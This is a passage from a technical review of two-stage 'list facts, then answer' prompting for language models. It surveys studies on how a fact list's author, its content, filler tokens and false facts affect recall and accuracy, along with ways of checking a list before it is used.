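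The speaker can matter a great deal, but perhaps for a different reason than Yu, An and Schubert give. Tsui's models were more critical of the user's text than of their own, so a new instance in PREP might help by questioning bad facts as well as by using good ones more. The scores alone aren't enough to separate these effects, because both would raise accuracy.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that a model can also give extra weight to its own words. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it reconsider, sometimes with advice supposedly from another model. It changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5 per cent when it couldn't. The effect disappeared when the researchers told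 it that the visible answer came from a different model. A listing model that follows PREP's instructions doesn't state an answer, so it has none to defend. But if it has already settled on an answer while choosing the facts, a new instance should find it easier to disagree with that answer.

Changing only the stated author seems to have a much smaller effect. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, showed 40 model versions the same answer with different labels. The versions rated it 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another model's. In a matched test of 34 versions, every version corrected every wrong answer under either label. Tsui's effect may have been so much larger because Tsui moved the text into a different speaker's turn.

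Recent models also don't treat the user as the highest authority. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models a wrong answer to a trivia question, either from a "verified source" or from a user who claimed to be a domain expert. The source's answer overturned 45 to 88 per cent of previously correct answers in seven of the models, including GPT-5.4. Most models followed the user less. In one test, for example, gpt-oss-20b gave the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one 75.4 per cent of the time when the wrong answer came from the source, and 25.4 per cent when it came from the user. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both, and Gemini-3.1-Pro followed neither.

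Kumar and Chopra also varied the wording of the source's note and found that hedged notes had the least effect in every open model they tested. PREP's second prompt introduces the list as "facts", with no hedge and no author. That label may influence the second model as much as the list coming from a user does. However, the disputed text in all these experiments is an answer, and a list of background facts may have a different effect.

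Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026) raise a more direct objection in *Not the Example, but the Process*, which tests models on mathematics. They had models write a practice problem with its solution and then solve the real problem. When GPT-4.1 did both within one prompt, it solved 57.9 per cent of a set of grade-school problems, against 48.8 per cent with no practice problem. When they gave it the finished practice problem in a fresh context, it solved only 49.1 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, they also measured attention, the weighting that determines how much each part of the text affects the next word. The model gave the practice problem more attention when it had just written it than when it was given the finished version, which is the opposite of what would follow from Yu, An and Schubert's explanation.

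Practice problems differ from fact lists, and a worked solution may help mainly by getting the model to write out its steps. GPT-4.1 can do far better than 58 per cent on such problems, so the prompts probably discouraged it from writing out its working, and the single-prompt version may have brought some of that working back. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that text becomes more useful when a new instance reads it.

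### Other reasons a new conversation might help

The new instance may simply have a tidier prompt. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that models do worse when information is spread over several turns than when it is all in one message. PREP puts the facts, the question and the instruction together. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports that even frontier models, newer than those in the PREP experiment, still do worse over several turns than with the same information at once.

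Old replies can also make later ones worse. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced models' earlier replies in real conversations with one-sentence summaries, or kept only the latest exchange. The quality of the next response often stayed the same, with about an eighth of the context. They also found that errors and habits of style could carry over from earlier replies, much as Phi-3 kept writing numbered facts. If clutter in the context is the problem, deleting the first request and presenting the list neatly should help no matter who seems to have written the list.

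*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested fresh sessions with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, but for reviewing work instead of answering questions. The model looked for 150 errors that Song had planted in code, documents and scripts. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6 per cent on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. A single review in the old session scored 27.1 per cent, which was not significantly worse, and a second review there scored 21.7 per cent. Song excluded one of the twelve sets of results because its records could not be trusted. A fresh context may well help this model, but the advantage is small and uncertain.

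PREP's versions change the list's author and the layout of the final message together, so they can't separate these explanations. An experiment that could would need to keep the layout fixed and vary the supposed author of the list, with both true and false facts in it.

### When the list contradicts what the model knows

PREP's second prompt instructs the answering model to use both common sense and the information, but it doesn't cover cases where the list contradicts what the model already knows. Models often follow the text they are given. *MillStone* (2025) describes an earlier test by Su and colleagues, built on 533,000 pairs of claims and evidence. The models tested were highly receptive to outside evidence but preferred evidence that matched what they had learned.

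*When to Trust Context* (2025) gave six models passages with altered, incorrect details. The models followed the passages more often on questions where they were unsure or didn't know the answer than on facts they knew well. A list of facts therefore has the most influence where the model needs help, which is useful if the list is right, but the model is also least able to notice errors there.

Kumaran and colleagues measured the same tendency more precisely. When Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its first answer, contrary advice lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as a correct probability calculation would justify, while advice that agreed with it had roughly the right effect. If the supposed adviser was right 60 per cent of the time, the model changed its mind in more than half the cases unless its initial confidence was above 0.92. In PREP both instances have the same weights, so the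 list will usually agree with what the answering model would have recalled. But the listing model may occasionally recall a fact wrongly, and the answering model might then accept the mistake even if it would have got the fact right alone.

Some tasks show hardly any conflict. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, asked models to turn short data records, some of them deliberately false, into sentences. An automatic judge rated the sentences' faithfulness to the data from 1 to 5, and sentences based on false records scored only 0.05 points lower than those based on true ones. But unlike answering a question, restating a record doesn't require a model to decide whether it is true. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) found that repeating assertions in the prompt changed some answers but not others, depending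 on the model and the question.

When two supplied statements conflict, their sources can affect which one a model chooses. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting records about invented people, places and organisations, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge. All 13 preferred a record with a named source to one without, and 11 preferred records from governments and newspapers to those from individuals. Repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse the preference.

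The facts in PREP's list come from a model's memory, so the list has no source. A developer could make the answering model follow the list more closely by calling it verified. But Kumar and Chopra's evidence suggests the model would then also follow the list's false statements more closely, including on questions it could have answered correctly by itself.

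## Why relevant facts can help a model recall an answer

When both calls in a two-stage pipeline use the same weights, the fact list contains only what the answering model had already learned. The list can still help, because a model can't always produce a stored fact in reply to a question.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* measured how often this happens, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. The researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the part of the article leading up to the fact, usually about 100 words, and having it finish the sentence or answer a question about it. The answer never appeared in that text. They tested recall by asking four questions without the article. Two followed the article's order (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95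 to 98 per cent of the facts, but with reasoning off they failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent.

Some of that gap comes from the scoring. A model got credit for storing a fact if it passed either of two tests, but for recalling it only if it passed all four. But scoring is unlikely to explain why models recalled obscure facts so much less often. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and 99.5 per cent from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 63.3 per cent of the obscure ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones. Most models also did worse on reverse questions when they had to produce the answer themselves, but not when they could pick it from four options.

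The storage test resembles prompting with a fact list, since it puts related statements before a question and leaves out the answer. But people wrote those statements, probably in the same words the model saw in training, whereas the first model in two-stage prompting has to recall the facts itself.

With reasoning turned on, the models gave correct answers for about 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts they had failed to recall, but for at most about 20 per cent of the facts they hadn't stored. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the model deduces the answer from other facts, because a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the facts it would need to deduce it.

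A reasoning trace contains related facts, but it also gives the model more computation before it answers. Gekhman and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the effects of the two.

### Measuring recall with pass@k

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, all of which can run with reasoning on or off, on two sets of 1,000 questions. The first was SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) describe in *SimpleQA Verified* how they selected these from an OpenAI benchmark after removing duplicates and correcting wrong answers. About 60 per cent of the questions ask for a date, a person or a number, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*. The second set came from EntityQuestions and used four templates, such as "Who is the author of [X]?" Gekhman and colleagues chose templates with many possible answers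 to make lucky guesses unlikely.

Their main measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They sampled 100 answers to each question. If c of n samples are correct, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen samples are wrong. If 5 of 100 answers are correct, pass@1 is 0.05 and pass@10 is about 0.42. The score for a test set is the average over its questions.

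Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, which is what matters to someone who runs a pipeline once. Pass@100 measures whether the model can reach the answer at all, but a user who doesn't know the answer would have to pick it out of up to 99 wrong ones.

Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both test sets, and the gap often widened as k grew. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled. Reasoning therefore produced correct answers that up to 100 direct attempts had missed, in addition to making likely answers more likely.

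Of the 1,000 SimpleQA-Verified questions, 903 need only one fact, so the benefit of reasoning probably doesn't come mainly from splitting hard questions into steps. Gekhman and colleagues also found no sign that the more complex questions gained more, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

### Extra computation from meaningless text

To test the effect of extra computation alone, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Flash's reasoning trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy was 0.206 with reasoning off and 0.262 with the filler. On EntityQuestions, the filler raised accuracy from 0.457 to 0.554.

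Part of the gain might have come from running the model in its reasoning mode, which its training may have favoured. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues tried a single "Let me think." in that mode, and the model did worse than with the long filler. One question asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With reasoning off, Flash answered 2019. It gave the correct year, 2018, after its normal reasoning and after the long filler, but not after the single phrase. The normal reasoning had only restated the question and planned a search.

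Filler can help because a language model does a limited amount of computation at each token. Extra tokens let it do more, and later tokens can use results from earlier ones. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found direct evidence of this in two large open models. They could read the facts a question needed from the models' internal states at the filler tokens, and copying those states from one question to another made the other question's answer more likely.

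More filler wasn't always better. To compare lengths, Gekhman and colleagues used a summary measure, Ω, which averages the relative improvement in pass@k over every k from 1 to 100 and gives each k a weight equal to k:

Ω = Σ k × [(pass@k with treatment − pass@k with reasoning off) / pass@k with reasoning off] ÷ Σ k

If a treatment raised pass@k by a fifth at every k, Ω would be 0.2. On SimpleQA-Verified, Ω rose with small fluctuations as the filler grew to 2,048 tokens, then fell steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. No length of filler matched real reasoning.

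Ω understates how much filler helps someone who wants a single answer, because it gives most weight to large k. With normal reasoning, Flash's accuracy was 27.9 per cent on 975 of the SimpleQA-Verified questions and 56.9 per cent on 961 of the EntityQuestions questions. These sets differ slightly from those in the filler test, but filler evidently gave most of the gain in single-answer accuracy. When a pipeline beats a direct prompt by a few points, much of the gain may therefore come from the length of the list. The PREP experiment had no filler condition, so it can't rule this out.

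Filler also helps some newer models. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt required models to immediately answer questions that chain two facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Adding the numbers 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46 to 60 per cent. In other models, repeating the question several times worked about as well as filler.

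### Related facts with the answer removed

Gekhman and colleagues call the other effect factual priming, after the finding in psychology that thinking about one concept makes related ones easier to remember. They tested it in five steps:

1. Run Flash on the question with reasoning on and keep the trace.
2. Have Gemini-2.5-Pro extract the facts from the trace, leaving out search plans, bare names and interpretations of the question.
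3. Remove statements that only repeat the question.
4. Remove statements that give away the answer. This step ran twice, once with the correct answer and once with the answer Flash had given.
5. Give Flash the question and the remaining facts, with reasoning off.

The control repeated the sentence "There is no factual information in the context." until the text was as long as the list. The facts gave considerably higher pass@k than this filler on both test sets and recovered most of the gain from full reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the reasoning trace with the list while leaving reasoning mode on. This worked even better, and on EntityQuestions it matched full reasoning with far fewer tokens before the answer.

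The list of Nepal's kings described earlier came from this experiment. Flash had named all ten kings in its reasoning. After the filter removed the tenth, Birendra, the other nine names were enough for Flash to recall him.

The nine names narrow the question by showing that the count runs through the Shah kings, which rules out Jitari Malla, Flash's unaided answer. They also number the seventh king, which rules him out as the tenth, the answer Flash gave when it got filler. Flash then only has to add the next name to a familiar sequence, which is much closer to the text a model sees in training than a bare question about the tenth king. Some of this is elimination, so "priming" may be too narrow a term.

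The filter kept statements that mentioned the answer without connecting it to the question, so a list could still contain Birendra's name in a sentence about something else. The model might have taken the name from there. To check this, Gekhman and colleagues removed every statement that mentioned the correct answer. Pass@k fell but stayed well above the filler control. Related facts therefore help even when the list doesn't name the answer, though the name accounts for some of the gain.

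Flash may also have made less use of the filler tokens in this control than of neutral text, because the filler contained a statement that the context had no facts and the prompt included an instruction to ignore an unhelpful context. The filler experiment with "Let me think." doesn't have this problem, and the facts also outperformed that filler when reasoning mode was on.

### How close this comes to two-stage prompting

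The last step is almost the same as PREP's second call, and the experiment is the best available evidence that the content of such a list matters as well as its length.

However, the list itself took much more computation to produce. Flash wrote a full reasoning trace, which already ended in an answer, and a stronger model extracted the facts from it. In an ordinary pipeline, the listing model is only told to write relevant facts. It may not find the same ones, especially if the useful facts only came up while Flash was trying out possible answers.

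Nobody could use the filter in practice, because it needs the correct answer, and nobody would want to. If the listing model writes that Birendra was the tenth king, a real pipeline should pass that on, so the experiment probably understates how much a good list can help. But the experiment is also too favourable in one respect, because step 4 also removed the statement behind each wrong answer that Flash had reached. A real pipeline would pass on such statements along with any other false facts, and Gekhman and colleagues found that false facts in a trace were associated with more wrong answers.

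A fact list might also raise a cautious model's score by making it more willing to guess, which could look like better recall. Epoch AI found that, given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82 per cent of the SimpleQA Verified questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 per cent. If Flash is as ready to answer as its successor, increased willingness to guess would explain little of its gain, but the same experiment on a Claude model would need to count refusals separately.

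The effect is probably smaller in current models. Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning helped the weakest of their three models most and the strongest least. Their strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 54.5 per cent on SimpleQA Verified, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1 per cent (Google DeepMind, 2025). There is still some room for improvement, since *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that frontier models needed reasoning to recall 10 to 20 per cent of the facts it tested.

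### Whether trained models still need a separate list

If a model has trouble recalling facts it has stored, training might fix this without any list. *Beyond Reasoning* tested this by rewarding models for correct answers given with no reasoning. The researchers removed test questions that asked about the same facts as the training questions, so the models couldn't score better by memorising answers. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 30.2 to 46.4 per cent and Qwen2.5-72B from 34.6 to 49.6. Across three smaller models and three datasets, training raised scores much more than chain of thought or a majority vote over 32 answers did.

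The training seems to have made the models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce, while adding few new ones. Reward can reinforce a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces it. On Natural Questions, one or two attempts after training did as well as 16 or 32 before it, but the gap between the trained and untrained models was much smaller at 256 attempts. The trained model's first choice was right about 52 per cent of the time on questions where the correct answer had appeared 9 to 16 times in 128 attempts before training, compared with 6 to 13 per cent where it had never appeared. On the much harder SimpleQA, where the models started at around 4 or 5 per cent, training gave no meaningful improvement.

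Training can also improve recall when the model does reason. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA with a similar reward and raised its score from 60.1 to 70.0 per cent. On Natural Questions, which the model hadn't trained on, the score rose from 30.7 to 34.9. The model's reasoning grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average and didn't look any better. Often the trained model just stated the correct answer sooner, so a list of facts that people find sensible isn't necessarily what helps a model most.

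Neither experiment included a separate listing call, but Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) used one in *From Storage to Access*. They gave small Qwen models a question and up to ten short statements about the people and things in it, after removing any statement that contained the answer. In the first stage of training, the model added more facts, and a frozen, untrained model answered from the combined list. The listing model's reward depended on that answer, much as in Rainier. In the second stage, the listing model learned to answer the question itself, using chain of thought and no added list.

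The table shows average accuracy in per cent. "Familiar" means the three datasets used in training, whose questions combine several facts, and "new" means four others. Ying and colleagues tested models trained on HotpotQA on the new datasets.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, familiar | Qwen2.5-7B, new | Qwen3-8B, familiar | Qwen3-8B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, chain of thought | 24.0 | 29.7 | 26.1 | 39.3 |
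| Untrained, recitation | 28.2 | 38.2 | 30.9 | 37.2 |
| Trained only to answer, chain of thought | 27.1 | 32.5 | 32.3 | 39.6 |
| Trained in both stages, lists facts first | 33.2 | 35.5 | 34.9 | 38.4 |
| Trained in both stages, chain of thought only | 33.1 | 38.9 | 34.5 | 41.4 |

After both stages of training, listing facts first made almost no difference on the familiar datasets and lowered accuracy by about three points on the new ones. The model no longer needed to list facts, but practice at listing them had helped it learn. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.4 per cent after both stages and 31.9 per cent after training only to answer.

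Among the untrained models, by contrast, recitation helped Qwen2.5-7B on both groups of datasets. It also helped Qwen3-8B, which has reasoning built in, on the familiar datasets, but lowered its score by about two points on the new ones. These are small models that started with some retrieved statements, so the results may not carry over to a frontier model answering from memory alone. But they suggest that a separate listing call helps most with models that haven't learned to recall facts before answering, and that training can remove the need for it.

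The newest models can also chain several facts with no written reasoning. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, asked for an element whose atomic number matched the length of an inventor's surname. To find the inventor, the model had to get from Einstein's birthplace to a river, a capital city on it and that city's airport. With no reasoning tokens, GPT-6 Astra was right 20 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 62 per cent when the question named the birthplace, 70 per cent when it named the river instead, and 100 per cent when it named the capital. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0, 4, 0 and 30 per cent on the same four questions.

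Subramani suspects that Astra does better because of its looped design, which passes text through some layers more than once, giving it repeated chances to retrieve a fact. The test used a few invented questions with 20 to 50 attempts each, and naming the city shortens the question as well as supplying a fact. Still, even Astra did much better when it had fewer facts to recall. With reasoning on, it could write out the intermediate facts within a single call.

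## How false and unsupported facts affect the answer

Unlike the filtered lists that helped Flash, an ordinary fact list reaches the answering model with its errors still in it.

A recalled fact can be false. *Beyond Factuality* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from FLAN-T5, a 2022 Google model. When asked who wrote the song "The Glory of Love", the model generated the statement that Irving Berlin did, and the final answer repeated the mistake. Billy Hill wrote the song.

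An extracted fact can be missing from the source. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) describes a summary that says a Japanese spacecraft landed on the asteroid Ryugu, although the source text mentions only "an asteroid". The name is correct, but the text doesn't support it. Naming the asteroid Bennu would be both unsupported and false.

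A fact can also be true but irrelevant. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the question is what to call rain, sleet or snow that contains a lot of acid. A search system found an accurate passage about ice pellets, and the final answer was "icy rain".

A web search would reveal the mistake about Irving Berlin but confirm the claim about Ryugu. Comparing the summary with its source would show that the source doesn't support the Ryugu claim. Neither check would remove the claim about ice pellets.

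### The audit of Gemini's reasoning traces

To find out how often false facts go with wrong answers, Gekhman and colleagues used a separate Flash call with web search to check each fact extracted from the 100 reasoning traces Flash had written for each question. They excluded traces that had no facts or whose facts the checker couldn't judge. The table compares the remaining traces.

| Questions | Correct answers when every fact was true (%) | Correct answers when at least one was false (%) |
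|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4 | 26.4 |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1 | 32.2 |

Some of the facts counted as false may be true but obscure, because the checker was told to mark a fact incorrect if it found no evidence for it. Gekhman and colleagues checked 20 verdicts by hand, ten of each kind, and agreed with all of them. With so small a sample, the error rate for either kind could still be as high as about a quarter.

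The bigger problem is that harder questions, such as those about obscure people, will produce more false facts and more wrong answers, even if the false facts do no harm. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared traces whose facts were all true with other traces for the same question. They kept questions that had at least ten traces of each kind, and left out those where both kinds were always right or always wrong. They plotted each question as a point, with the accuracy of its all-true traces on the horizontal axis and the accuracy of its other traces on the vertical axis. If false facts made no difference, the points would scatter around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

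If those lines pass through zero, Flash is 16 per cent less likely to answer a given SimpleQA-Verified question correctly when the facts include a false one than when they are all true (for example, 42 per cent of the time instead of 50). For EntityQuestions, the relative drop is 14 per cent. The raw figures in the table give relative drops of 36 and 55 per cent, so most of the raw gap probably comes from differences in question difficulty.

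Even the smaller drop may not be due entirely to false facts. An accuracy estimated from as few as ten traces is noisy, and noise on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even when there is no real effect. Causation could also run the other way, if a model already heading for a wrong answer writes false facts to fit it.

### How errors add up in a longer list

A longer list has more chances to contain an error. Suppose that each fact is true with probability t, independently of the others, and that the list has n facts. Write c for the accuracy when every fact is true and h for the accuracy when at least one is false. The pipeline's accuracy is then

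tⁿ × c + (1 − tⁿ) × h

With t = 0.95 and the EntityQuestions rates, a list of five facts is entirely true 77 per cent of the time and leads to a correct answer about 62 per cent of the time. A list of ten is entirely true 60 per cent of the time and leads to a correct answer 55.5 per cent of the time.

This is only an illustration, because several of its assumptions are wrong or doubtful:

- Errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that confuses two people will get several facts wrong at once, which leaves more lists entirely true than the formula predicts.
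- One false fact does as much damage as five, and a trivial error does as much as a crucial one.
- Extra true facts bring no benefit, although they are the reason to write a longer list.
- The rates come from reasoning traces, and fact lists may behave differently.
- The whole gap between 71.1 and 32.2 per cent is due to false facts.

The last assumption matters most. If a false fact lowers accuracy by only 14 per cent, as the within-question comparison suggests, h is about 61 per cent instead of 32. Accuracy is then about 69 per cent with five facts and about 67 per cent with ten, so doubling the list lowers it by less than two percentage points instead of nearly seven.

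But t may fall as the list grows. Chen and colleagues found that LLaMA, an early Meta model, made more factual errors in longer passages and on topics whose Wikipedia pages had fewer visitors. Asking for ten facts is probably a bad idea when the model can reliably produce only five.

### Whether relevance matters more than truth

Chen and colleagues reported that the relevance and coherence of background knowledge mattered more to the final answer than small factual mistakes, which seems to conflict with the audit. They had FLAN-T5, LLaMA and ChatGPT write passages for 500 Natural Questions items and 500 turns of conversation about Wikipedia topics, and for comparison they used a search system called DPR to retrieve passages from Wikipedia. A model then answered with one of these passages in its prompt.

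The table gives the results on Natural Questions when the writing models saw no examples. Automatic measures produced all the scores.

| Source of the passage | Supported by evidence (%) | Relevance (0 to 1) | Coherence of the paragraph (0 to 1) | Answers judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 97.78 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 36.86 |
| FLAN-T5 | 58.40 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 32.47 |
| LLaMA | 94.20 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 42.00 |
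| ChatGPT | 83.63 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 43.35 |

ChatGPT's passages were much less well supported than DPR's but still led to better answers. LLaMA's passages also led to better answers than DPR's, despite scoring slightly lower on relevance. FLAN-T5's passages were by far the least factual and led to the worst answers. In the conversations, only LLaMA's passages did better than DPR's.

The conclusion rests mostly on comparing generated text with retrieved text. Chen and colleagues also measured, within each type of text, how well each property predicted whether the answer was correct. They used Somers' D, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association. For generated passages on Natural Questions, it was 0.15 for factuality and −0.02 for relevance. In the conversations, it was 0.24 for factuality and 0.09 for relevance. For the passages DPR retrieved for Natural Questions, relevance was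 the better predictor, at 0.19 compared with 0.04 for factuality.

Nearly everything DPR retrieved was true, so its passages differed mainly in whether they were relevant to the question. Models asked to write about a question usually stay on topic, so their passages differed more in whether they were true. The fact list in two-stage prompting is also generated text, and both studies found that false facts in such text are associated with wrong answers, though the association in Chen and colleagues' data is weak.

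The association may be weak partly because many errors don't affect the answer. LLaMA's passage on "The Glory of Love" got a minor detail wrong but correctly named Billy Hill as the songwriter, and the answer was right. Such an error counts the same in Gekhman and colleagues' audit as naming the wrong songwriter. Neither study measured how much more harm crucial errors do.

### What happens when researchers insert false statements

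Experiments that insert errors avoid the problem of question difficulty. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) used a chain of four models to analyse company finances. The first extracted figures from official filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a report and the fourth reviewed it. Only the first model was given the filings, so this was a facts-only design with extra stages. After the first stage, a program changed 346 figures, shifting amounts by 15 to 40 per cent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. With no checks along the way, 60.7 per cent of the false figures reached the final report.

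In a facts-added design, the answering model can compare the list with the source, but it may still copy errors from the list. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. One model sent a message to a second model, which also had good evidence of its own, such as the relevant Wikipedia paragraphs. The researchers used five sets of tasks and five receiving models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5. The receiving models could solve 2,667 items without the message, but they got 297 of these (11.1 per cent) wrong with it. The rate reached 32 per cent for one combination of model and task. In 77 of the 82 cases that the researchers examined, the receiving model had copied the first model's wrong answer.

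The usual precautions did little. Labeling the message "unverified tool output" made no significant difference, although Kumar and Chopra found that hedged notes swayed open models less. Neither instructing the receiving model to put the evidence first nor letting it answer before it saw the message helped. Step-by-step reasoning helped some models and hurt others. In many failures, the model cited the right evidence but still adopted the wrong answer.

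These messages contained a draft answer, so they were more like a fact list that leaks the answer than a list of background facts. When Gong and colleagues changed only the stated conclusion, the answers shifted significantly in four of nine tests. A false background fact probably has less influence than a false conclusion. Some wrong messages helped on questions the receiving model couldn't solve alone, usually because the right answer appeared in the reasoning.

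False evidence also affects newer and larger models. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) tested 800 requests for advice, such as whether to get vaccinated, before and after adding fabricated evidence. The evidence changed 29 per cent of GPT-5's suggestions and 37.6 per cent of Qwen2.5-72B's. The fabrications were designed to persuade, unlike a listing model's accidental errors.

Models recover much better in mathematics. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted false mathematical facts into the reasoning of nine open models, on problems that all nine could solve. Most still reached the right answer almost every time. In seven of the nine, the false fact made the reasoning only 10 to 22 per cent longer. The models often wrote something like "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and worked the point out again.

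A false fact should be harder to recover from when the model can't work out the right answer and can only try to remember it, as with who wrote a song. The size of the error also matters. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted whole lines of faulty reasoning instead of single statements, and accuracy dropped sharply. It also dropped sharply when the inserted reasoning was about a completely different question. When asked, the models could usually tell that this text was irrelevant, but they tended to continue it when it appeared in their own reasoning.

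### Why the answering model seldom catches the errors

Without a source, a model can only judge whether a statement is plausible. Singh and Pawar asked five models to find the false figures immediately after they were inserted, with no access to the filings. GPT-4o found 72.0 per cent of them, and the best model, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87.0 per cent. Changes to percentages were often absurd enough to notice, but a cost figure that is 13 per cent too high can easily look normal. By the final report, GPT-4o's detection rate had fallen to 50.9 per cent, because models later in the process had turned the figures into calculations and prose.

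Those changes were random, whereas the errors in a recalled list are statements that the listing model scored as likely, so they will tend to look plausible to a similar model too. *MillStone* notes that in Su and colleagues' test, reasonable-looking conflicts caused more confusion than explicit factual errors.

The second model is least likely to correct a false fact when it has the same weights as the first. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) collected 111 answers in which a model had made a factual error and then built further claims on it. When they asked the model for the fact separately, without its earlier text, it gave the right answer only twice. The questions were obscure, so a second instance of the model would have been little help in correcting the errors.

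Sadi and colleagues also replaced the first wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5 to 48.1 per cent. But replacing it with a different wrong fact worked about as well. Researchers who find that correcting a false fact improves answers therefore need to test a wrong replacement too before they can attribute the improvement to the correction.

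A stronger answering model may help. In one of von Recum and colleagues' tests, a model with 1.5 billion weights solved 65.3 per cent of the problems after the researchers disrupted its reasoning. When the larger QwQ-32B took over from the same point, it solved 97.1 per cent. These were again problems the models could work out for themselves, so the gain on questions that depend on memory could be much smaller.

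### Checking the list before the second call

Facts are best checked before the answering model uses them. When Singh and Pawar added a check after each of the first three stages, the share of false figures that survived fell from 60.7 to 16.2 per cent. The first check alone caught 75.4 per cent, and all three together caught 76.9. A single check at the end left 58.4 per cent in the report, but the comparison is unfair because no later model could act on what that check found. The checker was a simple program that compared numbers with reference data, which few users have for an ordinary fact list.

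The obvious way to check recalled facts is to search the web for each one, as Gekhman and colleagues did in their audit. This adds at least one call per fact, so a two-call pipeline that lists ten facts would need at least twelve calls. A pipeline that can search could also search for the answer itself, so checking each fact makes more sense when the answer is a judgement or a plan that no web page contains.

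A checker can check extracted facts one at a time or check the whole text at once. Peisakhovsky and colleagues compared these approaches, using four large models from 2024, on summaries of news articles in which they had marked every unsupported detail they could find. Checking the whole summary, with step-by-step reasoning first, gave an average F1 score of 0.60, while splitting the summary into single facts and checking each one gave 0.55. The whole-summary method found 57 per cent of the errors and the single-fact method found 48 per cent, with similar rates of false alarm.

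That result doesn't clearly favor whole-text checking. Without step-by-step reasoning, it scored only 0.46, or 0.54 when the prompt included examples. For Llama-3.1-405B, the piecemeal method was slightly better. A fact list is also already split, so checking its items separately requires no extra step.

Splitting a text into single claims can itself cause errors. *DecMetrics* (2025) notes that the claims may all be true and still misrepresent the text they came from. For example, if a sentence says that sales rose only in the north, the extracted fact "Sales rose" is true but could mislead the answering model. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests a compromise in which the checker takes one fact at a time but also sees the full original claim. For a fact list, the equivalent would be to show the checker the surrounding passage.

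Both methods have trouble with statements like the one about Ryugu. True details that weren't in the source were the most common type of error that Peisakhovsky and colleagues' models missed. To find out why, the researchers replaced such details with false ones, such as the wrong city, and the model caught 88.1 per cent of them. It had apparently missed the originals because they matched what it had already learned. This does little harm to accuracy when what the model learned is correct. But if it has learned something false, it will probably miss that too, and someone who tries to trace the answer to the source will find nothing there.

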